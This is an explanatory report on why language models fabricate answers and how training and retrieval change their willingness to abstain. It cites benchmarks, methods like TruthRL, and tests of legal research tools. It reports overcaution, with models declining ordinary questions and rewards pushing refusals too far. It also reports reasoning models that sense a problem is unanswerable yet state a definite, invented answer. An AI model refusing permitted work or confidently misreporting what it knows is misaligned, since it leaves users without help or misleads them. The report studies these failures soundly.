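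Training a model on a specialised field had opposite effects in different models. These are average rates on invented terms from each model's own field:

| Field | General model | Rate | Specialised model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

Training on medical text could help a model recognise that a disease is invented, because the model has seen the names of so many real ones. MedGemma's result fits that idea, but BioMistral's does not. The same training also makes a model more fluent in medical language, which could help it produce a convincing explanation of a disease that does not exist. Three pairs of models are too few to tell which effect is usually stronger, and the specialised models may also differ in how their developers taught them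 to respond. Even MedGemma, the best of the specialised models, treated nearly half of the invented medical terms as real, so a hospital or law firm cannot safely assume that a specialised model will recognise when something in its field is made up.

### From invented things to rare real ones

Most users ask about things that exist, so these results matter more if models treat rare real subjects similarly. To test this, the team collected real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and others that appear at least 500 times. They compared how often eight models abstained on each group, using four kinds of question about terms and four about names, which gave 64 pairs of rates.

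Abstention on invented things correlated more strongly with abstention on rare things (0.755) than with abstention on common things (0.322). The 64 pairs are not independent, since each model contributes eight of them, but the difference is large enough to suggest that invented names are a useful stand-in for rare ones.

The correlation suggests that a model which answers freely about invented diseases will also answer freely about rare ones, but it does not show how many of its answers about rare diseases will be false. A model that explains a rare disease may be right, whereas the benchmark counts any unqualified explanation of an invented disease as wrong.

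Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the best of the six models at declining to answer questions about invented things, but they also tended to decline more questions about well-known things. Part of their success seems to come from a general tendency to decline, which is unhelpful to a user who asks about something ordinary.

*PhantomBench* includes only two leading commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and Flash also judged its own replies. Averaged over the four kinds of question, they gave information about invented things in roughly 14% to 33% of cases, depending on the model and whether the question was about a term or a name. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience suggest that newer models might do much better, but that test cannot confirm this because its questions are about real facts.

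### How independently knowledge and fabrication change

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly depends on both how much it knows and how it handles the rest:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it could not answer gives the share of all questions it answered falsely. This is 49% for GPT-5 (0.81 × 0.61) and 37% for GPT-5.5 (0.86 × 0.43). If GPT-5.5 had kept the older model's hallucination rate of 81%, the share would have been 35%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave fewer false answers because it knew more, although its slightly greater tendency to guess added back about two points. The rise from 81% to 86% may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the questions GPT-5.5 could not answer were a different and probably harder group.

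Lowering a model's hallucination rate can reduce its wrong answers more than adding knowledge does. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 9 fewer correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but about 17 fewer wrongly. If Claude Fable 5.1 kept guessing as often when it lacked the answer, its accuracy would have to rise from 68% to about 93% to bring its wrong answers down to 5%.

However, the two measures are partly linked, because a model that declines to answer more often also loses some correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore have learned more facts than its accuracy of 59% suggests. If both models had learned the same facts and Claude Fable 5.1 only answered more of the doubtful questions, its extra answers would be 9 right and 17 wrong, or about a third right. Those guesses would lower its net score, but they might be useful in a quiz or in a search for leads that the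 user will check anyway.

Questions about invented terms and names have no correct answer, so a model loses nothing by declining them. Even so, the six open models' hallucination rates on these questions ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. The models are similar in size, so most of the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to respond. Size and accuracy scores are poor predictors of this behaviour, so developers have to measure it separately for each model.

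## Can a model be trained to decline, and does that carry over to new kinds of question?

Developers can train a model to decline many of the questions it would get wrong, and in the best experiments the model loses few correct answers as a result. The behaviour carries over well to similar collections of factual questions, but much less reliably from mathematics to obscure facts. A model that has learned to decline when it lacks a fact may also still answer a question that leaves out essential information.

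### Labelling what the model does not know

The older approach is supervised fine-tuning on examples that include "I don't know" replies, as in Kang's experiment with unfamiliar questions. The developer first has to find out which questions the model can answer.

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does this by testing the model. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version of it with these steps:

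1. The model answers each training question 256 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. If none of the 256 answers is right, the team replaces the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Otherwise they keep the correct answer.
3. The model trains on the resulting questions and answers by ordinary next-token prediction.

This rule is lenient about what counts as known. If a model has a 1% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so the team would usually keep the answer to that question.

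Longer replies often mix claims that the model knows with claims that it doesn't, so a single label for the whole reply is too crude. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, introduced UNITcut, one of the methods that Becker's team later tested, to remove individual claims. It splits each training reply into claims and looks at which other tokens the model might have produced at each point. Another model sorts these alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. Each token then gets a score:

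token score = probability of alternatives that keep the meaning / probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of its token scores. Suppose a reply gives the population of Paris as 2 million. If the model puts 60% of its probability on ways of writing that number and 30% on other numbers, the token score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. If every other token in the claim scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.33.

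The team removed the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training data and had a language model rewrite the replies using only the remaining claims. A reply with no claims left became an apology. The cutoff is relative, so the method removes a quarter of the claims even if the model knows nearly all of them. A developer can choose a different share.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on long human-written answers about subjects such as finance and biomedicine, then had it write biographies. UNITcut raised the share of supported claims from 50% to 71%, but lowered the informativeness score from 15.6 to 10.0 out of 100. GPT-4o assigned this score by comparing the replies with another model's, ignoring whether they were true. For the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the share of supported claims rose only from 50% to 54%, and informativeness fell from 47.5 to 39.7.

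A second method from the same team, UNITref, keeps the full reply and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. This preserves more information, but the reader has to check the listed claims.

### Scoring an abstention above a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning needs no "I don't know" labels, because the model produces its own replies and learns from their scores. TruthRL, from Meta and two universities, scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. It samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

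Suppose a group of eight replies has five wrong answers and three abstentions. The average score is −0.625, so the abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. If another group has five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average is +0.5 and training makes abstentions less likely. Abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If abstentions also scored −1, all eight replies in the first group would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them.

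Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The table shows, in percent, how Llama 3.1 8B then answered CRAG test questions from memory. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 47 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 29 |
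| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as wrong | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 43 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 70 |

TruthRL removed almost two-thirds of the wrong answers and lost only 1.4 points of accuracy. The hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, fell from 74% to 27%. R-Tuning lost about 14 points of accuracy, and the answers it still gave were less reliable than the original model's. Fine-tuning, rather than the refusals, probably caused most of that loss, since fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered accuracy by 11 points.

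Qwen2.5 7B lost more correct answers. TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers also fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, so the model declined some questions it used to answer correctly.

How over-cautious a model becomes depends on the score it gets for abstaining. Wei and colleagues raised that score from 0 to +0.5 in a version of the test where Llama also received documents. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell further, from 56.6% to 50.5%. *CalibraRL* (2026), another method for models that receive documents, addresses over-caution by adjusting the score for "I don't know" according to how often the model's other replies to the same question are right.

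Reinforcement learning on facts can make a model more accurate without teaching it to decline. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, reward a sentence if the two things it connects often appear together in Wikipedia, which is a rough but useful sign of truth. When the team checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those whose pair never appeared together were correct, compared with 81% of those whose pair appeared together at least 20 times. The training raised accuracy for all six models on all five main tests, but it penalised a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer.

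The same team also trained Qwen3 4B with KnowRL, a method meant to encourage abstention. Longer training made the model refuse more often without making it more accurate. The comparison measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many wrong answers those refusals prevented.

### Teaching one model several levels of caution

The TruthRL scores set the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, but some products need more caution than others. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which suggests that one model could be trained to follow whatever threshold the prompt states.

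Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at ByteDance, and it failed. Their model declined about equally often whatever threshold they gave it, and too often at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), also partly from ByteDance, traced the failure to a step in the training method. After subtracting the group's average score from each score, the software divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In a group with four abstentions, which score 0, and four wrong answers, a threshold of 50% means each wrong answer loses 1 point, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At 90%, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the average is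 −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. After the division, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1 in both cases, so the model has no reason to treat the two thresholds differently.

He and colleagues removed the division. To keep large penalties from then dominating the training, they multiplied all scores at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. At the end of training with t = 0.9, a right answer scores 0.1 points and a wrong one scores −0.9. Answering still has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

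Raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% made a model with 4 billion weights decline about 49% of questions instead of 19%, averaged over eight tests. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

Wu, Liu and colleagues found a different solution, in which the model states its confidence and the product withholds any answer below the chosen threshold. The reward is

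y − (p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right with probability q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and states 90%, it scores −0.45 on average, whereas stating 20% scores +0.04. The model can still attempt every question, and it does best by stating its confidence accurately.

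### From one set of questions to another

All these methods use training questions with known answers, but users ask questions the developer has never seen. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) warned in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* that methods tuned on one set of questions might work poorly on other subjects. They proposed having several models challenge each other's answers instead, which avoids this training but takes more computation per answer.

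TruthRL carried over well to other factual questions. After TruthRL training, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer wrong answers on all three collections below, though it had not been trained on any of them. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several facts.

| Test | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 43.9 | 43.8 | 49.2 | 30.9 |
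| HotpotQA | 34.0 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 | 8.2 | 64.7 | 16.0 |

These are all short factual questions in English, so the result does not show that the behaviour carries over to very different requests. Qwen2.5 7B's share of right answers on MuSiQue also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended heavily on the training method. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%.

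The R-Tuning result probably reflects a loss of ability, though it looks like extreme over-caution. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone also cut accuracy on GSM8K, from 83.0% to 16.3%, perhaps because the model learned to give short answers without working through the problem. If the same happened with R-Tuning, the model could no longer solve most of the problems, and declining was often the right choice. A version trained on its own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", still solved 79.5% of them.

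Confidence training is harder to carry over from mathematics to facts. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to state its confidence on mathematical problems only, then tested it on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. The model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56% before training. On hard mathematics, the same training raised this figure from 72% to 90%.

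The team concludes that a model can learn calibration separately from knowledge. Their result supports a modest version of this claim. When the product withheld answers below 50% confidence, the model made the right choice between answering and declining on 54% of SimpleQA questions, up from 14% before training. But it could answer only about 6% correctly, so declining every question would have been right about 94% of the time. The trained model must still have given wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

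He and colleagues trained on mathematics and HotpotQA. They measured how far a model's accuracy fell short of the level the user requested. If the user asks for 80% and the model gets 65% of its answers right, the shortfall is 15 points. If the model meets the target, the shortfall is zero. The table gives the average shortfall over ten targets from 0% to 90%, for a model with 30 billion weights. Ordinary training rewards only right answers.

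| Test | Right when the model must answer (%) | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, trained on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 47 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

The model met every target on AIME but missed the targets on AA-Omniscience by about 21 points on average. Low accuracy alone cannot explain the difference, because the model could solve only about a quarter of the AIME problems. Training on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, did not prepare it well for harder factual questions.

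On SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, the answers the model still gave were hardly more accurate than when it had to answer every question. Its score on another measure, which deducts points for wrong answers, improved from −0.31 to −0.13, so it did decline more often, but it was poor at choosing which questions to decline. Users most need a model to decline when it lacks the relevant fact, but He et al. point out that missing facts cause most of the errors on this test and make confidence less useful for deciding when to decline.

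Some results are more encouraging. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. On PopQA, a test of factual questions on subjects outside its training, the model declined more of the questions it should have declined and only modestly more of the ones it could have answered.

### Questions that lack something

A model may also need to decline a question even though it knows the subject well. If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight, no amount of veterinary knowledge supplies the answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark from Meta, gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They cover these situations:

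- Nobody has an established answer.
- The question rests on a false assumption.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The supplied information leaves out something essential.
- It is unclear what the user wants to know.

Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false assumption counts as abstaining. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in this share mean little.

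The models, from 2024 and early 2025, almost always abstained on one collection of questions with no known answer, but almost never did on medical questions with missing patient details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and the three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion weights, had nearly the same average score. On the benchmark's questions about recent events, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less.

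Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. When a problem lacked a necessary figure, the reasoning models often invented one. They sometimes noted the uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematical problems.

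The team also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Fine-tuning and training on human preferences improved abstention in most situations, but fine-tuning made it much worse when essential information was missing. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happened because the training rewarded definite answers. That fits the TruthRL experiment, where the same kind of reward eliminated abstentions.

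A small change to the training data may prevent much of the damage. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that reinforcement finetuning could cut refusals by more than 80%. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, the model recovered much of its ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. It also improved at refusing on factual questions, which is further evidence that some of the skill carries over from mathematics.

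An easier option is to tell the model in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when it should not answer. In AbstentionBench, this made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more unnecessary refusals.

Studies of models' internals may explain why training on one situation helps only partly with another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to decline, much as the Bielik models recognised invented athletes and wrote about them anyway. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals caused by ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests depend on internal directions that overlap only partly. A model trained to refuse in response to one of these signals may therefore need separate examples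 for the others.

### Why the boundary is hard to teach

A developer can't use the same set of refusal examples for every model, because whether "I don't know" is the correct label depends on which facts the model has stored. GPT-5 has stored most of the Wikipedia facts that Gemma 3 1B lacks, so refusal examples made for Gemma would teach GPT-5 to decline questions it can answer. Examples made for GPT-5 would teach Gemma to answer questions it can only guess at, which Kang's experiments suggest would encourage it to make things up.

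The label can even be wrong for the same model in a different mode. GPT-5, for example, could recall some facts only when it used reasoning before answering. A developer who tested it with reasoning turned off would label those facts unknown, and could train it to decline questions about them in a product where reasoning is turned on.

Further training also changes which questions a model can answer. If a developer labels questions about a handbook "I don't know" and later trains the model on the handbook, the old labels become wrong. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it scores the model's current replies, so once the model learns to answer a question, it soon starts to earn rewards for answering it. Wei and colleagues added fixed labels from the 256-answer test to TruthRL and gave extra credit for declining the questions marked unknown. The average net score over the four tests,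 with documents supplied, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels going out of date during training.

Training a model for another purpose can also make it less likely to decline. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can have this effect, and that when fine-tuning is used to teach a model to decline, the behavior carries over poorly to other subjects and models. A company that fine-tunes a cautious commercial model on its own documents should therefore retest how often the model declines, even if none of the training examples concern refusing.

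### How did the newest models come to decline more?

Google's Gemini 4 models have low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, but it is not possible to tell from these rates how Google achieved them. Rewards like TruthRL's could lower the rates, and so could refusal examples chosen for the model or training that makes it follow instructions more closely. Researchers at ByteDance and Meta have published such methods, so large companies are clearly interested in them. However, the published experiments used models with 4 to 30 billion weights, and they are not evidence that any company used these methods in a commercial product.

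Becker's team tracked refusals through the published training stages of OLMo 3, an open model, and found a sharp rise after fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, also an open model, the last stage instead reduced abstention on AbstentionBench. The two tests use different kinds of question, but the contrast suggests that the choice of rewards and examples matters more than the amount of later training.

The instruction in AA-Omniscience to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer may also explain some of the low rates, since similar instructions increased abstention in AbstentionBench. Users rarely include such an instruction, so a model that declines often in the test may guess more in ordinary use. Running the same questions without the instruction would show how much of the caution comes from the model's training.

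## Does access to documents or search remove the problem?

Models fabricate less when they have access to documents or a search tool, but they still do it. On one 2026 benchmark, web search cut a leading model's hallucination rate from 60% to 30%. Legal research tools that search large collections of real cases have still described those cases wrongly.

Retrieval means finding documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The model can then use that text instead of relying only on its weights.

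### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether she can return opened headphones. A typical product handles the question in four steps:

1. The product or the model decides whether to search. Some products search every time, while others leave the choice to the model. If the model wrongly assumes it knows the shop's rules, it makes no search and may invent a rule.
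2. The model turns the question into a query, such as "return opened audio equipment". A badly worded query can miss the rule, and no query will find one if the handbook doesn't cover opened goods.
3. Search software selects passages. It may look for matching words, or it may convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. Both methods can return the wrong passage, such as last year's rule or the rule for unopened headphones.
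4. The model writes an answer from the passages. It may overlook an exception, or add a 30-day limit that none of the passages mentions.

An error at one step often leads to an error at the next. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by a different judge. The search had probably matched the name "Luther", and the model then presented the case as an answer.

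### The same model with search off and on

The clearest way to measure the effect of search is to test the same model with and without it. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, does this for two models from late 2025. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent. These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience because the two benchmarks use different questions and scoring.

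| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most with research questions and medical guidelines, where both models did worst without it. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases or to Claude on coding, where the rates rose by two or three points, which may be due to chance.

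Claude had the higher average error rate without search but the lower one with it, so a developer can't choose a model for a search product from its closed-book score. With search, Claude's error rates were also nearly equal across the four subjects. Its remaining errors may therefore come more from how it uses sources than from gaps in its knowledge of particular subjects, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

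### Legal research tools sold as reliable

Vendors of legal research tools made strong claims for retrieval. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to two tools from Thomson Reuters, one from LexisNexis, and GPT-4, which had no access to documents. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, and others asked about conflicts between courts or recent changes in the law.

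The team graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Accurate answers were correct and had valid sources, while incomplete answers were refusals or correct answers without citations. The table gives percentages. A hallucinated answer could have more than one cause.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
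|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65 | 42 | 19 |
| Incomplete | 18 | 25 | 62 |
| Hallucinated | 17 | 33 | about 19 |
| Hallucinated answers with poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Hallucinated answers with an inapplicable source | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Hallucinated answers with faulty reasoning | 28 | 61 | 49 |

Lexis+ AI failed most often because its search found the wrong material. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different legal concept. Westlaw's tool more often found useful material and misread it. In one answer, it took a court's description of an announcement by the company behind the game *Second Life*, that it would recognise players' intellectual property, and reported it as the court's own ruling. The team could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not the exact passages the model received, so it relied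 partly on judgment to identify these causes.

Ask Practical Law AI left many answers incomplete because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Leaving answers incomplete limited its errors but did not make the answers it completed more reliable. About half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer some questions it would otherwise have declined.

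These scores are for products from 2024. The legal website LLRX advises caution in using them now, since both companies released new assistants in 2025 (*“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, 2026).

### Later tests of legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found much better results in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing which product each answer came from. Three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search averaged 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower. The specialised tools scored about 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid sources.

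The products in this test may be better than average, because vendors took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider pointed out in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were missing. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. Graders could award partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained fabrications.

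A test that did include the market leaders had worse results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in American states, such as whether a state lets people claim benefits while they start a business. It compared the answers with a survey that government lawyers spend six months a year compiling. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

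The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the government survey but often answered yes when a state had no such law. When asked which states can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, it misread child support laws as allowing this. The tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut the context explaining each question, which may have lowered its score. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws. On a sample of 24 questions, it changed half of its answers when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

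A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. It keeps each law together with its definitions and cross-references, and has a model judge every provision that passes a keyword filter. The researchers checked the 181 laws that STARA had apparently reported in error and found that 135 were real laws missing from the government survey. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

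The team did not make the same full correction to the commercial tools' scores, so those scores are not comparable with the 92%. Of 47 apparent Westlaw errors sampled, though, only 5 turned out to be right. Better retrieval and careful document preparation can make a large difference, but STARA needs about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or about 50 minutes when it runs four tasks at once.

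These tests don't show whether legal tools as a group have improved since 2024, because each used different products and tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly.

### When the right document is missing

A search tool usually returns its closest matches even if none answers the question, so the model has to recognise when they are not good enough. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. In 1,670 of the excerpts, Demir replaced the right statement with a similarly worded one from another case. He also added a sixth option, "none of these".

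When the right statement was missing, six language models still chose a wrong one in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (the older GPT-4o-mini) of cases. Most were small, cheap models, and Demir set their reasoning to the lowest level above none, so stronger models allowed more reasoning might do better. But ordinary users' questions lack the test's "none of these" option, which hinted that the answer might be missing.

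Demir also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong statement in 30% of these cases, but it rejected the right statement in 26% of the cases that included one. The six language models rejected the right statement in less than 8% of those cases. Accepting Gemini's choice only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. A product could run such a check before showing an answer, but a person would need to review the disagreements.

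### Retrieval compared with training on the documents

A retrieval system is much quicker to update than a model's training. If a shop changes its refund rules, the developer can replace the document and the next search can find the new version. Training on the new rules means producing new study texts, training again and checking that the model has not lost other facts. But the developer of a retrieval system also has to remove or label old documents. STARA reported a Michigan method of calculating benefits that applied only to claims from before October 2000, because the old rule was still in the state's laws.

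Retrieval can also give users a source to check, whereas a model answering from its weights cannot reliably show where it learned a fact. But the user still has to open the source, read it and decide whether it supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues think wrong descriptions of real cases are potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the software was hiding citations to overruled cases, which would leave users without a source for the claims most likely to be false.

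Training costs more at the start, while retrieval adds to the cost of each question because the model has to read the retrieved passages. Tang's team needed 120 million tokens of study text to teach a model 200 short passages. A product that added five such passages, or about 750 tokens, to each prompt would reach the same total after 160,000 questions. The break-even point is probably later, since writing a token and training on it costs more than reading one. A shop with few customers or frequently changing rules would usually save money with retrieval.

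Retrieval helps most on subjects about which little has been written. Smith and colleagues estimated that a model would need trillions more weights to reliably recall the literature on preventing rural school dropout, a subject on which OpenAlex lists 32 works. A search tool only has to find the relevant work. But if that work contains an error, there may be no other source to contradict it.

### What a model needs to know before it searches

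A model that can search still needs knowledge of its own. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model must understand the context and abbreviations in a question to search efficiently. For example, an employee might ask whether she can use her PTO during FMLA leave. A model can write a better query if it has learned that PTO means paid time off and FMLA means the Family and Medical Leave Act.

In a harder case from the legal tests, Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was really about negligence. The tool had to recognise the legal issue before it could search for the right material.

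A model also needs knowledge to notice a bad source or an impossible conclusion. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Knowing how American courts are ranked should have been enough to reject that claim. But prior knowledge can also mislead a model. If its training data mostly described a general rule, it may follow that rule even when the retrieved document contains an exception.

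A model must also judge when it needs to search. According to Jackson and colleagues, poorly calibrated models may search when they already know the answer and fail to search when they don't. A developer can prevent missed searches by making the product search every time, but this makes easy questions slower and more expensive to answer. Search also doesn't make up for poor reading comprehension. In the Active Reading study, a small model did much worse than a larger one when both had the same articles in their prompts.

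### Which unfamiliar questions search helps with

Search helps most with rare facts that someone has published. A model has trouble recalling who played harmonica on the theme from *The Rockford Files*, but a simple search can find the name on Wikipedia.

Whether search helps with facts missing from the training data depends on what the product can search. Web search can find news from after the training cutoff. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT cited better sources than the specialised tools only on questions that needed the latest information. A company can connect its private handbook to its own assistant, but a public chatbot cannot access it. Even a large collection may leave out the kind of document that holds the answer. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had set out in regulations or policy documents.

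Search is less reliable for things that do not exist. If a traveller asks about the invented Storyhouse bookshop, an empty result is a good reason for doubt, but a small real shop may also have no website. In the 2024 legal test, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected mistaken assumptions about the law in the questions. GPT-4 often did the same without any documents, so retrieval may not be the reason.

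Search can help with some questions that ask for familiar facts in an unfamiliar form, but not all. If a model cannot name the famous child of a given mother, a page about the family can supply the answer. But unusual wording can also make a search fail, as when STARA's keyword filters excluded relevant laws because the laws used different phrases. A retrieved page is unlikely to help if the difficulty is in reasoning, as in counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", because the question already contains all the information the model needs.

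## What should a developer expect when users can ask anything?

A developer should expect users to ask about subjects the training never targeted. Some of the answers will be false, even if the product does very well in its own field. Meta had this problem with Galactica, a language model for science. The company put a public demo online in November 2022 and took it down three days later.

### What Galactica was good at

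Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, tried to build a model to replace search engines for scientific knowledge. They trained it on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific material instead of collecting as much web text as possible. Of these tokens, 83% came from 48 million papers and only 1% from web pages. The rest was mainly code, reference works and databases of things such as proteins and chemicals. The largest version had 120 billion weights and went through the collection about four times.

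This worked well in the fields that the collection covered best. When the team asked the model to write out 434 well-known equations from their names, it got 68% right, compared with 49% for GPT-3, a general model from OpenAI. But its score ranged from 84% in mathematics to 36% in economics. On high-school chemistry questions it scored 48%, while Chinchilla, a general model with 70 billion weights, scored 58%. The team suspected that a collection of research papers contains too little school-level material.

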